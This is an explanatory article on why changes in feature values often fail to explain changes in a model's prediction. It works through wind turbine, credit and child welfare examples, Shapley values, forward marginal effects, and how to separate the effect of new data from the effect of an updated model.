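# Changes in feature values as explanations of a model's prediction: why they often fail and how domain experts use them

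## What it means to explain a prediction by what changed

A predictive model takes a row of data about a machine, a person or an account and returns a number, often the probability of some event. When a model scores the same machine every day, its prediction changes, and the people who act on it want to know why. Most of them start by comparing the old data with the new to see which values changed. This can badly mislead them, because a large change in one input may have had no effect on the prediction, while a small change in another may have caused the entire difference. Someone who knows the machine can still learn something from the comparison, even without access to the model.

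In *Why did the prediction change?*, a thesis on models that predict brake pad failure in wind turbines, Wang (2024) gives a typical version of the question: why did the prediction change so drastically over the weekend? Suppose the model put a turbine's risk of failure at 10% on Friday and 23% on Monday, while the brake temperature rose from 50 to 58 °C and the hydraulic pressure fell from 150 to 130 bar. Which reading explains the increase in predicted risk?

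A *feature* is one input to the model, such as the brake temperature or a count of recent stoppages. A *feature value change* is the difference in a feature's value between two cases, here +8 °C and −20 bar. The *prediction change* is the difference between the model's outputs for those two cases, here 13 percentage points. A *contribution* is the share of a prediction, or of a prediction change, that an attribution method (a procedure for dividing up the output) assigns to one feature. Both changes can be calculated by subtraction alone, but a contribution also depends on how the model uses the feature's value.

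### From readings to a risk

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, plus a constant. A decision tree applies a series of threshold tests, and the answers lead to an end point, or leaf, that holds the output. *RbX* (Lemhadri, Li and Hastie, 2022) shows a small tree for credit applicants. It tests, in order, whether an external risk score is at most 72.5, whether the last credit inquiry was at most half a month ago, and whether the oldest account is at most 253 months old. An applicant who passes all three tests lands in a leaf with 686 earlier applicants, of whom 131 had a good payment record, so the output is 131/686, or 19.1%. The turbine models in Wang's thesis add up the outputs of many such trees.

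A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, but a sum of contributions can fall outside that range, so many models add in *log-odds* and convert the total to a probability at the end. The log-odds of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). For 10% that is ln(0.10/0.90), or about −2.2. For 50% it is 0, for 90% it is +2.2 and for 99% it is +4.6. Going from 50% to 90% is a rise of 40 percentage points, or 2.2 in log-odds. Going from 90% to 99% is a rise of only 9 points, but 2.4 in log-odds. Contributions can be on either scale, and a reader needs to know which in order to compare them.

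Suppose the turbine model is linear in log-odds, with each extra degree adding 0.1 and each extra bar of pressure subtracting 0.01. The temperature change contributes 8 × 0.1 = +0.8, and the pressure change contributes −20 × −0.01 = +0.2. Together they raise the log-odds from −2.2 to −1.2, which raises the predicted probability from 10% to 23%. Temperature accounts for four fifths of the rise in log-odds.

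With a linear model, it is easy to divide the total change in a prediction among the features. When the effect of one feature depends on the value of another, there is no single obvious way to divide it. The most common choice is the Shapley value, which averages a feature's effect over every order in which the features could switch from their values in one case to their values in the other.

### Compared with what?

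Those contributions were measured against Friday's data, the *reference case*. A reference case is the case, or set of cases, against which a method measures a contribution. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in their survey of such methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that every method whose contributions add up needs a reference case, even if its user has not knowingly chosen one. Common choices are a row of zeros, the population average, or a sample from the training data.

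The choice of reference can change the sign of a contribution. Compared with Friday, Monday's 58 °C contributes +0.8. If the average turbine in the fleet runs at 60 °C, the same 58 °C contributes −0.2 compared with that average. Both numbers are correct. The first helps explain why this turbine looks worse than it did on Friday, and the second helps explain why it looks better or worse than the rest of the fleet. Lemhadri and colleagues warn that ordinary tables of data may have no natural reference at all. Contributions mean little if they are measured from a reference case whose prediction means little to anyone.

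For a change over time, though, the earlier case is an obvious one to compare against. *Delta-XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) argues for this using sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A 50% risk is good news for a patient who was at 90% but bad news for one who was at 10%. In the paper's illustration, a patient's risk climbs from 10% to 90% and then falls to 70%. Explaining the 70% on its own still highlights whatever makes the patient high-risk, while the doctor wants to know what drove the recovery. The illustration doesn't show how often this happens, but the same reasoning applies to turbines.

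It also helps to distinguish a feature's value from its contribution, because the contribution can change while the value stays the same. In Wang's example of house prices, being near the bay may raise the predicted price of one block of houses a good deal, but raise that of another block with the same value for that feature much less, because the second block lies in an area that floods. In practice, the distinction confused two wind turbine analysts who tried out an explanation tool for Zytek's *Systems for Usable Machine Learning* (2025), partly because the values themselves, which were aggregates of sensor signals, meant little to them.

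A positive contribution also does not imply, in general, that raising the feature will raise the output, as *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) shows, though it is easy to read it that way. For example, a model might predict a risk of 5% below 60 °C, 20% between 60 and 80 °C, and 8% above 80 °C, because turbines that ran hotter than that in the training data had already shut down. A reading of 70 °C then contributes +15 percentage points against a reference of 50 °C, but raising it to 85 °C lowers the output by 12 points.

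### Three questions in one

"Why did the risk go up?" can mean at least three things: why the model's output changed, what changed in the world, or what we should do about it. The first is a question about a mathematical function and two rows of data.

In the weekend example, the answer to the question about the output is "mostly the temperature", whether the brake pad wore down, the weather turned hot or someone replaced the sensor with one that reads high. In each case, the model received 58 instead of 50. Telling these causes apart takes other evidence, such as the weather record, the maintenance log or an inspection of the pad. Sarpong and Commey point out that most attribution methods measure associations relative to a chosen reference, and that these show cause and effect only under assumptions about how the data arose, which people rarely state and which rarely hold.

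Knowing which feature values changed is even less help in deciding what to do. Cooling the temperature sensor with a bag of ice would bring the predicted risk back down but wouldn't fix the brake. Zytek raises the same worry about *counterfactual* explanations, which give the smallest change to the input that would have altered the output, as in "the bank would have approved the loan had the salary been $10,000 higher". They sound like advice even when the model captures no causal relationships. The decision also depends on things that appear in no feature, so even a good explanation of the output can't settle it. The turbine analysts could do nothing, add a line to a report or send an urgent alert. An inspection means sending technicians up the tower, which is expensive and can be dangerous, but a missed failure costs more.

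### Fidelity and accuracy

An explanation can be good in more than one way, because people use explanations to answer different questions. Zytek uses a distinction from the computer scientists Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Marko Bohanec between an explanation's *fidelity*, which is how well it describes what the model does, and its *accuracy*, which is how well it holds for new cases in the world, whatever the model does.

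One can check fidelity and accuracy separately by turning the explanation into a rule, such as "a turbine whose brake temperature jumps by 8 °C over a weekend is at higher risk". Fidelity can be tested by feeding the model rows with and without such a jump and seeing whether its output rises. Accuracy can be tested by counting, in the maintenance records, how many turbines with such a jump went on to fail. Fidelity matters to someone asking why the output changed, and accuracy to someone asking what is going on with the turbine. Someone deciding what to do will usually want accuracy as well, plus some knowledge of causes and costs that neither property guarantees.

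The textbook chapter *Properties of Explanations* notes that a faithful explanation of an accurate model will also be accurate. But a faithful explanation of a mistaken prediction describes the mistake. For this reason, *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction* (Robnik-Šikonja, 2018) treats the correctness of an explanation as independent of the correctness of the prediction, though it reports that better models also tended to yield better explanations in experiments.

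Zytek worked with screeners in a Colorado county who decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. They had a risk score from a linear model with 461 features, and a display of how much each feature raised or lowered the score. One screener saw that missing birth dates for two parents counted strongly as a protective factor, and could not imagine that this protected anyone. Because the model was linear, the display probably described it accurately, but this entry was close to useless as information about a child's safety. Missing dates may be more common for families the agency hardly knows, though that is a guess.

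Zytek concludes that accurate explanations may be more useful than faithful ones to people like these screeners. The evidence is suggestive at best. It consists largely of requests about the interface, such as calling features "risk and protective factors", which concern vocabulary at least as much as accuracy. The study did not compare accurate explanations with faithful ones. Which kind is more useful probably also depends on the user. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, discuss a closely related choice and argue that it depends on the application. For example, someone refused credit has reason to ask what the lender's model did, while a biologist who trains a model to learn about genes cares more about the genes than the model.

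### What access to the model allows

How much of this anyone can find out depends on what they can get at.

Many people have only a table of past readings with the model's prediction for each row. They can calculate how the feature values and predictions changed and look for patterns, but in general they cannot recover how much each feature contributed to a prediction change. Suppose brake temperature and vibration rose and fell together in every record. A model that used only temperature could then have made exactly the same predictions as one that used only vibration, even though temperature contributes everything in the first model and nothing in the second. More records of the same kind would not distinguish the two models. If two records differ in a single feature, the whole prediction change is due to that feature, but such pairs will hardly ever occur with about 300 features, as in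 the turbine data.

Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *ExplainerPFN*, tried to estimate contributions from such records anyway. They trained a model on many synthetic datasets for which they had computed the Shapley values, so it could estimate the most probable contributions for a new table of inputs and predictions. It did about as well as methods that learn from two to ten correct explanations. This is useful to an auditor who has only the records, but the result is an informed guess about what models of this kind usually do. Fonseca and Stoyanovich state explicitly that it does not recover the contributions in any particular model.

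*Query access* means being able to give the model new inputs and read its outputs, without seeing its weights or code. With it, an engineer can investigate the question about the output directly, by putting Friday's temperature back into Monday's row and seeing what risk the model would have predicted. By repeating this with other features and combinations, the engineer can calculate contributions, search for counterfactuals and test what happens if the temperature climbs further. The main hazard is that the model will return a number even for a mixed row that may describe an impossible turbine, such as one with a Monday temperature and a Friday power output that never occur together.

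Full access adds the weights and the code. One can read the weights of a linear model or the thresholds of a small tree directly. With a neural network, one can compute gradients, the rates at which the output responds to tiny changes in each input. A sum of many trees is too large to read in full, so the practical gain is mostly speed, because some fast algorithms for Shapley values work only on trees. Such methods fit only one type of model. Wang preferred methods that need only queries, because the users of the explanations did not much care what type of model was used and the developers might replace it.

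Even full access to a model does not make an explanation more accurate in Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec's sense, because the weights contain no information about whether this particular brake pad has worn down. People who work with the same model also often have different access to it. In the turbine project, the developers had the models themselves, while the maintenance engineers, who knew most about turbines, generally saw only what the analysts selected and passed on.

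## Why a large change in a feature can leave the prediction unmoved

An invented model with three inputs is enough to show the problem. It predicts brake pad failure in a wind turbine:

log-odds of failure = −2 + 0.02 × (temperature − 60) + 0 × wind speed + 1.5 if vibration exceeds 4

Between Monday and Friday the temperature rises from 60 to 65 °C, the wind speed from 6 to 12 m/s and the vibration from 3.9 to 4.1 mm/s. On Monday only the constant contributes, so the log-odds are −2 and the risk is 11.9%. On Friday the temperature adds 0.02 × 5 = 0.1, and the vibration, now above 4, adds 1.5. This raises the log-odds to −0.4 and the risk to 40.1%.

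| Feature | Monday | Friday | Change in value | Contribution (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | 6 m/s | 12 m/s | +100% | 0 |
| Temperature | 60 °C | 65 °C | +8% | +0.1 |
| Vibration | 3.9 mm/s | 4.1 mm/s | +5% | +1.5 |

Vibration contributed 1.5 of the 1.6 log-odds, although it had the smallest percentage change. Wind speed contributed nothing, but someone with only the readings would probably start with it because it doubled.

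The terms add up in log-odds, so the order in which one switches the readings makes no difference there, but it does matter in percentage points. Putting Friday's temperature into Monday's row raises the risk by 1.1 points, from 11.9% to 13.0%. Once the vibration has crossed 4, the same five-degree change raises the risk by more than 2 points. Shapley values are one way to give each reading a single contribution in such cases.

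### Where the output is flat

The wind speed has a weight of zero. Real models often contain such features because developers tend to supply every feature they have and let training determine which ones matter. The lasso, a common way of fitting linear models, adds a penalty for the total size of the weights, so a feature keeps a non-zero weight only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) describes the child welfare model as a lasso. A list of changes in a family's record would not show a screener which features have a weight of zero.

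In a sum of trees, a feature has no effect if no tree tests it. *Lessons from Usable ML Deployments and Application to Wind Turbine Monitoring* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a turbine model with around 1,400 features. Brake pad failures happened about once a month across all the turbines. With so few failures to learn from, many of those features probably ended up in very few trees or none.

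Even a feature that the model uses can change a lot without affecting the prediction. In the invented model, vibration could rise from 1.9 to 3.9 without changing the risk. All tree models behave this way. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with two trees and two features. The trees test the first feature at 3 and 4 and the second at 2 and 3, which divides the plane into nine rectangles, and the output is constant within each one. The first feature can go from 4 to 4,000 without changing the output, but a step from 2.9 to 3.1 may change it considerably.

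Steps that small can matter in real models too. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested a published tree model that sorts cases into two classes. They searched around 2,200 test cases for changes of up to 0.004, on features scaled from 0 to 1, that would flip the predicted class, and found 258. In 35 of these, nearby training cases also belonged to different classes, so a boundary there was reasonable. In 137, the nearby training cases all had the same class, and in the other 86 there was too little data nearby to judge. Because they searched for the most damaging changes, ordinary day-to-day variation would flip the class much less often.

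Morales, Gisolfi and colleagues, in *Actionable Model-Centric Explanations (Student Abstract)*, ran a similar search on a forest of ten trees that classifies breast masses as cancerous or not. A standard attribution method ranked two features as highly important, and very small percentage changes in them, sometimes along with changes to other features, were often enough to reverse the prediction. They suggest that a doctor who sees this might repeat the laboratory test before relying on the prediction.

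A given change in log-odds also moves the output less when the output is already near 0 or 1. An increase of 1.5 in log-odds raises one turbine's predicted risk from 11.9% to 37.8%, but another's only from 99.3% to 99.8%. A chart of contributions in log-odds would show the same bar for both turbines.

Neural networks can have the same problem internally. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1. The output then stays at 1, so x can go from 2 to 200 without changing it. This is usually called saturation.

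Rounding can also hide a change. The child welfare screeners saw a score from 1 to 20, so the model's output could change without changing the score.

### Effects that depend on other features

Suppose a model's output is x₁ × x₂. If x₂ is 0, the output stays at 0 even when x₁ rises from 1 to 1,000. For example, a turbine model might multiply the number of degrees the brake is above its normal temperature by the share of the day it was in use. If nobody applied the brake that day, hot weather could raise its temperature without changing the prediction.

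When a model multiplies two features, one feature's contribution can also rise while its value falls. Zytek and Wang's paper describes a user who sees that the brake caliper temperature fell but its contribution to the predicted risk rose. The explanation can still be correct. If the excess temperature falls from 20 to 15 degrees while the share of time in use rises from 0.1 to 0.4, their product rises from 2 to 6.

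Some combinations also change the direction of the effect. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) suggests that a credit model might learn to count debt against people with low incomes and in favour of people with higher incomes. A new loan would then lower a low-income applicant's score but raise a higher-income applicant's score.

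Redundant features are harder to spot, because testing them one at a time makes them all look irrelevant. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) illustrates this with the logical expression "1 OR 1", which equals 1 if at least one of its two values is 1. Hiding either value alone leaves the answer at 1, which would suggest that neither matters, even though together they determine the answer. A turbine alarm that goes off when either the temperature or the vibration is too high works the same way. If both are too high and only the temperature returns to normal, the alarm stays on.

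Sometimes every change affects the prediction, but the effects cancel. In the earlier weekend example, if the hydraulic pressure had risen by 80 bar instead of falling by 20, its contribution would have been −0.8, cancelling the temperature's +0.8. The risk would have stayed at 10% even though the model used both readings. Changes in real life often have opposing effects like these. Barocas and colleagues point out that someone who takes a better-paid job to qualify for a loan also resets their length of employment to zero, and may be no closer to getting the loan.

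The effects of changing a single feature can cancel out if the output rises and then falls as the feature's value increases. Barocas and colleagues give another example, a model that prefers applicants with two to four years in their job to those with five or more. An applicant who goes from one year to six starts below the preferred range and ends above it. Chandra and colleagues found a similar reversal over a much narrower range in a model they trained on breast cancer data. As a measure of dents in the cell outlines rose very slightly, with everything else fixed, the predicted likelihood of cancer dropped sharply and then rose again. Three oncologists confirmed that this made no medical sense. Chandra and colleagues found such dips or bumps in almost every model they examined, and proved that in a sum of trees these can arise only where two different trees test the same feature at nearby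 thresholds. Moving the value past both thresholds can leave the prediction close to where it began, even though stopping between them changes it a lot.

A model can also ignore a feature because it relies on a correlated one. Suppose sensors A and B both measure the temperature of the gearbox oil and almost always agree. The lasso tends to keep one such feature and drop the other. If it keeps A with a weight of 0.02 and the oil heats up by 10 °C, both readings rise by 10 °C, but only A's affects the prediction. B's reading is still informative about the gearbox, since it measures the same oil. The choice of sensor matters when one fails. If A starts to read 30 °C too high, the log-odds rise by 0.6, but the same fault in B doesn't change the prediction.

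### The reading on the screen and the number in the model

The numbers a person looks at are often different from the model's features. The turbine features in Zytek and Wang's paper include the maximum of a vibration sensor's mean and the maximum of the standard deviation of a brake temperature. Suppose one feature is the highest daily average brake temperature in a three-day window. The averages are 52, 71 and 55 °C in one window and 68, 70 and 71 °C in the next. The feature is 71 °C in both windows, although anyone looking at the temperature record would see that the brake ran about 10 degrees hotter in the second.

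Aggregates can also move in the opposite direction from the readings. A brake that heats up and then stays at 80 °C has a high mean and a standard deviation close to zero, so a model that uses only the standard deviation would receive a lower value even though the brake is hotter. A single extreme reading can change a minimum or maximum while the rest of the record stays the same.

Categorical features are usually one-hot encoded, which means that each category gets its own column containing 0 or 1. A single change in category therefore changes two columns. If a turbine switches from normal to reduced power, the "normal" column goes from 1 to 0 and the "reduced" column goes from 0 to 1. If both columns have a weight of 0.4, the two contributions cancel and the prediction does not change. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021), a case study on estimating poverty, recommends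 adding up the contributions of all columns from the same original feature, which here would give the correct total of zero.

Developers transform features in other ways that have similar results:

- Binning replaces a number with a range. If a model has one category for all teenagers, a child's age can go from 13 to 17 without any change in the input.
- A logarithm turns equal ratios into equal steps. An increase from 10 to 20 and one from 1,000 to 2,000 are both worth 0.69.
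- Imputation fills in missing values, often with an average. If a temperature sensor fails on Friday and the software substitutes the average of 60 °C, the engineer sees a blank where the model gets a perfectly normal reading.

Zytek and Arnaldo's paper reports that satellite operators asked for a way to tell filled-in values from real ones, and that child welfare screeners had trouble with entries such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". In the child welfare studies, most of the confusion and distrust came from the features, and less from the type of model or explanation. These observations come from the team's own projects and lack a comparison group, but they cover several quite different fields.

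### Ranking the changes by size

The natural way to order a table of changes is to put the biggest first, but the changes are in different units (degrees, metres per second and millimetres per second), so someone has to decide how to compare their sizes.

In the Monday-to-Friday example, suppose the maintenance log records temperature in Fahrenheit, so the reading rises from 140 to 149 °F. Suppose also that this turbine's readings over the past month had standard deviations (a measure of typical spread) of 18 °F, 4 m/s and 0.1 mm/s. Each way of ranking the changes then gives a different order.

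| Ranked by | Largest | Middle | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw units | Temperature (+9) | Wind speed (+6) | Vibration (+0.2) |
| Percentage change | Wind speed (+100%) | Temperature (+6.4%) | Vibration (+5.1%) |
| Standard deviations | Vibration (+2.0) | Wind speed (+1.5) | Temperature (+0.5) |
| Contribution to log-odds | Vibration (+1.5) | Temperature (+0.1) | Wind speed (0) |

The size of a change in raw units is the easiest measure to dismiss, because it depends on the choice of unit. In Celsius, the temperature rises by only 5 and ranks below the wind speed, although nothing about the turbine is different.

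Percentages don't reliably avoid this problem, because they make sense only for quantities with a true zero. The same rise in temperature is 8.3% in Celsius, 6.4% in Fahrenheit and 1.5% in kelvin, and in kelvin it ranks below vibration. Percentage change is also undefined for a feature that starts at zero, as counts of rare events usually do.

Standard deviations remove the effect of units, but they depend on the data used to calculate them. If turbines differ a lot from one another, the standard deviation of vibration across the whole fleet might be 0.8 instead of 0.1. The change in vibration would then be a quarter of a standard deviation and drop to last place. Barocas and colleagues make the same objection to explanations of credit decisions that scale features by their spread in the training data. Another year in the job might be equivalent to $5,000 of extra income in one lender's data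 and $10,000 in a competitor's, so the two could give the same applicant different explanations. They would prefer a scale based on something outside the data, such as how much effort each change would take. Such a scale makes sense for an applicant who wants advice, but it still doesn't describe what the model did.

The ranking by standard deviations put vibration first, as the contributions do, but only by luck. Suppose the developers retrain the model, and the new version has a vibration threshold of 4.5 and adds 0.3 log-odds for each metre per second of wind. Wind speed now contributes 1.8 log-odds and vibration contributes nothing. The first three rows of the table stay the same because they don't depend on the model. The number of standard deviations does show how unusual a reading is, which may interest an engineer for other reasons.

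### Slopes and steps

To get from a change in a value to its effect, one has to bring in the model, and the simplest way is to multiply by a slope:

change in output ≈ slope × change in input

The slope is the rate at which the output changes per unit of the input at the starting point. Multiplying the slope by the change in the input gives a good estimate of the change in the output when the function is smooth and the change is small. At Monday's readings, each degree raises the risk by about 0.21 percentage points, so the estimate for a five-degree rise is 1.05 points, compared with a true figure of 1.09.

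The rule fails completely for vibration because the slope is zero at both 3.9 and 4.1. It predicts no change from either starting point and so misses almost the whole rise in risk. The slope in a tree model is zero everywhere except at the thresholds, where it doesn't exist. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), a paper on language models, notes that the same failure can occur in networks that use ReLU. Where the input to a ReLU is negative, the slope is zero, yet a step that makes the input positive changes the output.

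The slope of a smooth function can also misestimate the effect of a large change. If a feature gradually raises the log-odds from −2 to −0.5, the risk goes up by 26 percentage points, but extrapolating from the slope at the start gives 16 points and using the slope at the end gives 35. The errors can be far larger for a function that climbs steeply and then levels off, such as 1 − e^(−5x). It rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, but extrapolating from the slope at 0 gives a rise of 5, and using the slope at 1 gives 0.034.

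Statisticians call the effect of a change in one feature on the prediction a *marginal effect*, and most of them calculate it as a slope. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, argue that for models like these they should stop doing so and use a *forward marginal effect* instead. This is simply the difference between two predictions:

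forward marginal effect = f(x + h) − f(x)

Here x is the original row of data and h is the step, which can change one feature or several at once. Anyone who can query the model can calculate the change in the prediction from two predictions, without knowing where the threshold is. For example, changing vibration to 4.1 in Monday's row raises the predicted risk from 11.9% to 37.8%.

The user has to choose the step, and Scholbeck and colleagues think the choice depends on the subject matter. For body weight, a kilogram is a more natural step than a gram. When the task is to explain a change between two dates, the obvious step is the change that occurred.

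In *fmeffects*, Löwe, Scholbeck and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a random forest, a model that averages many trees, which predicts how many bicycles people in Washington, D.C. will rent each day. They added 5 °C to each day's temperature and changed nothing else. This raised the prediction by 2,699 rentals on one 8 °C day, but by an average of only 307 over all days. When they split the days into two groups by temperature, the extra 5 °C raised the prediction by an average of 728 rentals on days of up to about 16 °C and lowered it by 196 on warmer ones. The effects still varied within each group, with standard deviations of 437 and 355. So the same 5 °C could raise the prediction by thousands of rentals, leave it unchanged, or lower it, depending on the day. The averages leave out 48 of the 731 days because the extra warmth put them outside the range of the training data, where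 the forest's predictions are unreliable.

A forward marginal effect is an exact figure for the two end points, but it contains no information about what happens between them. A reader who learns that 0.2 mm/s of vibration added 1.5 log-odds may well assume that 0.1 would have added half as much. To guard against this, Scholbeck and colleagues propose a *non-linearity measure*. It compares the model's output along the way from x to x + h with a straight line between the two end points:

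non-linearity measure = 1 − (squared distance from the straight line) ÷ (squared distance from the average output)

Both distances are totals over the whole path. A value of 1 means the output follows the straight line exactly. A value of 0 means the line describes the path no better than a single average, and a negative value means it does worse.

When vibration rises from 3.9 to 4.1, the log-odds are −2 for the first half of the path and −0.5 for the second. Their average is −1.25, and the output is always 0.75 away from it, so the total squared deviation is 0.5625. The total squared deviation from the straight line is 0.1875. The measure is therefore 1 − 0.1875/0.5625, or about 0.67. If vibration rose from 3.9 to 5.9 instead, the forward marginal effect would still be 1.5, but nearly all of the path would lie beyond the threshold and the measure would be about −5. For wind speed, both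 totals are zero, so the measure is undefined.

In the bicycle model, Löwe and colleagues combined a temperature rise of 5 °C with a fall of 10 percentage points in humidity, and the measure averaged 0.36. Even for a modest change in the weather, a straight line is usually a poor approximation of the forest's predictions between the original and changed values.

The average effect of that joint change was 414 rentals, almost the sum of the separate averages for temperature (307) and humidity (108). Effects don't have to add up like this, and even when the averages do, the effects on individual days may not. In the "1 OR 1" example, changing either value alone to 0 has no effect, but changing both turns the answer from 1 to 0. A list of one-feature effects would contain two zeros and explain none of that change.

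### When changes in value are enough

For a linear model with known weights, most of these difficulties disappear. The change in output is the sum of each weight times the change in its feature:

change in output = w₁ × (change in x₁) + w₂ × (change in x₂) + …

In a linear model, multiplying the changes in feature values by their weights gives the exact change in the prediction, whatever the size of the changes or the starting point. The slope is the same everywhere, and the non-linearity measure is 1 for any change that moves the output. The value changes therefore explain the prediction change when combined with the weights. Without the weights, a list of value changes is no more informative than it was for the tree models.

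Multiplying each feature's change by its coefficient and adding the products gives the change in the prediction only if the model is linear in the features that the person sees. As Scholbeck and colleagues note, even a linear regression is nonlinear in a feature if it includes that feature's square. If the model works in log-odds, the products add up to the change in log-odds, and their effect on the probability still depends on the starting probability.

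The most important condition is that the terms add up, and each term can have any shape. In the Monday-to-Friday model, vibration has a threshold, but one can still find its contribution by looking up its term on both days, which is 0 on Monday and 1.5 on Friday. Old-fashioned credit scorecards work this way, with a printed number of points for each answer. Official 1985 guidance on US credit law, quoted by Barocas and colleagues, suggests that lenders find the main reasons for a refusal by looking for the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average score. On a scorecard that comparison is in points, so it already includes the weights. Barocas and colleagues add that it isn't clear whether lenders do this.

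## How to calculate what each change contributed

On a scorecard, the contribution of each change is the difference between the points for the old and new answers. Few models come with a table of points, but anyone who can query a model can do something similar by running it on rows that mix old and new values. This requires access to the model and both original rows, exactly as the model received them. If the developers updated the model between the two dates, it is better to have the old version too.

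Running the model on both rows first is a useful check that it reproduces the recorded predictions. If it doesn't, something besides the readings has changed, perhaps the code that prepares them. A new rule for filling in missing temperatures counts as a change to the model here, because the same sensor data would now lead to a different prediction.

### Separating new data from a new model

Write x₁ and x₂ for the old and new rows, and f₁ and f₂ for the old and new models. The prediction change then splits into two parts:

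f₂(x₂) − f₁(x₁) = [f₁(x₂) − f₁(x₁)] + [f₂(x₂) − f₁(x₂)]

The first bracket is the effect of the new data on the old model's prediction. The second is the effect of replacing the model while keeping the new data.

Suppose the developers of the Monday-to-Friday model retrain it on Wednesday, and the new version adds 1.5 to the log-odds only when vibration exceeds 4.5, instead of 4. The predicted risk rises only from 11.9% on Monday to 13.0% on Friday, but the old model would have predicted 40.1% on Friday. The changes in feature values therefore raised the predicted risk by 28.2 percentage points, and the model update lowered it by 27.1.

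One could also replace the model first. The new version predicts the same 11.9% for Monday's row as the old one, so in this order the update contributes nothing and the data contribute 1.1 points. Budhathoki, Michailidis and Janzing (2022), in *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes*, average the two orders, which here gives +14.7 points for the data and −13.6 for the model. They add that averaging is unnecessary where one order is more natural. An engineer who wants to know whether the update hid a warning should replace the data first rather than average, since neither model would have shown a rise of 14.7 points. That order requires running the old model on the new data. If the supplier has withdrawn the old model, the engineer can still replace the model first, using the saved prediction for Monday.

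Averaging can also hide changes completely. In an example from the same paper, the old model returns x, the new model returns −x, and x goes from 1 to −1. The output is 1 both times, and averaging assigns a contribution of zero to both the data and the model, although both changed.

Budhathoki and colleagues applied their method to the earnings of 595 heads of household in the United States. They fitted one linear model to survey data from 1976 and another to data from 1982, and asked why average earnings, on a logarithmic scale, had risen by about 9%. Changes in the model accounted for 76% of the rise and changes in people's circumstances for 24%, mostly because everyone had more work experience. Education contributed nothing because nobody's education had changed. For the person whose earnings rose most, who had gained six years of experience and worked 50 weeks a year instead of 40, changes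 in circumstances contributed more than changes in the model. Both models were regressions fitted after the fact, so the 76% includes anything that raised pay generally, including inflation if the survey figures were not adjusted for it.

### Switching the readings one at a time

With the model held fixed, the remaining task is to divide the first bracket among the features. One starts from Monday's row, changes one reading at a time to its Friday value, and records how far the prediction moves at each step. Wind speed has no effect at any point, so four predictions are enough for the example:

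| Readings at Friday's values | Log-odds | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2.0 | 11.9% |
| Temperature only | −1.9 | 13.0% |
| Vibration only | −0.5 | 37.8% |
| Temperature and vibration | −0.4 | 40.1% |

If temperature goes first, it adds 1.1 percentage points and vibration then adds 27.1. If vibration goes first, it adds 25.8 and temperature adds 2.4. The averages over the two orders are the Shapley values:

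| Feature | Contribution (probability) |
|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.017 |
| Wind speed | 0 |
| Vibration | 0.265 |
| Total | 0.282 |

For any number of features, the formula is:

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

φⱼ is the contribution of feature j, d is the number of features that changed, and the sum runs over every set S of the other changed features. v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have their new values and the rest have their old ones. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of the changed features in which exactly the features in S come before j. The second is the effect on the output of switching feature j to its new value after the features in S.

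Lloyd Shapley devised the formula in 1953 to divide a team's earnings among its members. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) recounts the proof that it is the only rule with the following four properties. The contributions add up to the total. A member who never makes a difference gets nothing. Two members who always make the same difference get the same amount. When two games are added together, each member's contribution is the sum of their contributions to the two games. For a change over time, the second property means that a feature whose value stayed the same always gets zero.

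The proof doesn't show that every order deserves equal weight for a particular turbine. If the log shows that the temperature rose on Tuesday and the vibration on Thursday, an engineer could reasonably use that order and report 1.1 points for temperature and 27.1 for vibration.

An exact calculation needs a prediction for every combination of old and new values, which is 8 for three features and about a billion for 30. Budhathoki and colleagues did this for up to 30 inputs within minutes. Beyond that, the usual solution is to randomly sample orders in which to change the features. Each order takes one query per changed feature, and the steps in any complete order add up to the exact prediction change, so a correct total doesn't show that enough orders were sampled. A better check is to repeat the calculation with fresh orders and see whether the individual contributions stay about the same.

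### Subtracting two sets of contributions

Many systems already calculate each feature's contribution to every prediction, measured against a general reference such as the average turbine. A shortcut is to subtract Monday's contributions from Friday's and present the differences as the reasons for the change, as Wang's interface for turbine analysts does.

The problem appears even in the simple model f = x₁ × x₂. Here, x₁ is how far the brake is above its normal temperature and x₂ is how long it was in use, both in arbitrary units, with (0, 0) as the reference. If the brake stays equally hot but is in use for three times as long, the input changes from (1, 1) to (1, 3) and the output rises from 1 to 3.

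| | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions at (1, 1), measured from (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Contributions at (1, 3), measured from (0, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Difference between the two rows | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Contributions at (1, 3), measured from (1, 1) | 0 | +2 | +2 |

Subtracting the old case's attributions from the new case's assigns half of the prediction change to x₁, even though x₁ never changed. Using the old case as the baseline for the new one assigns the whole change to x₂.

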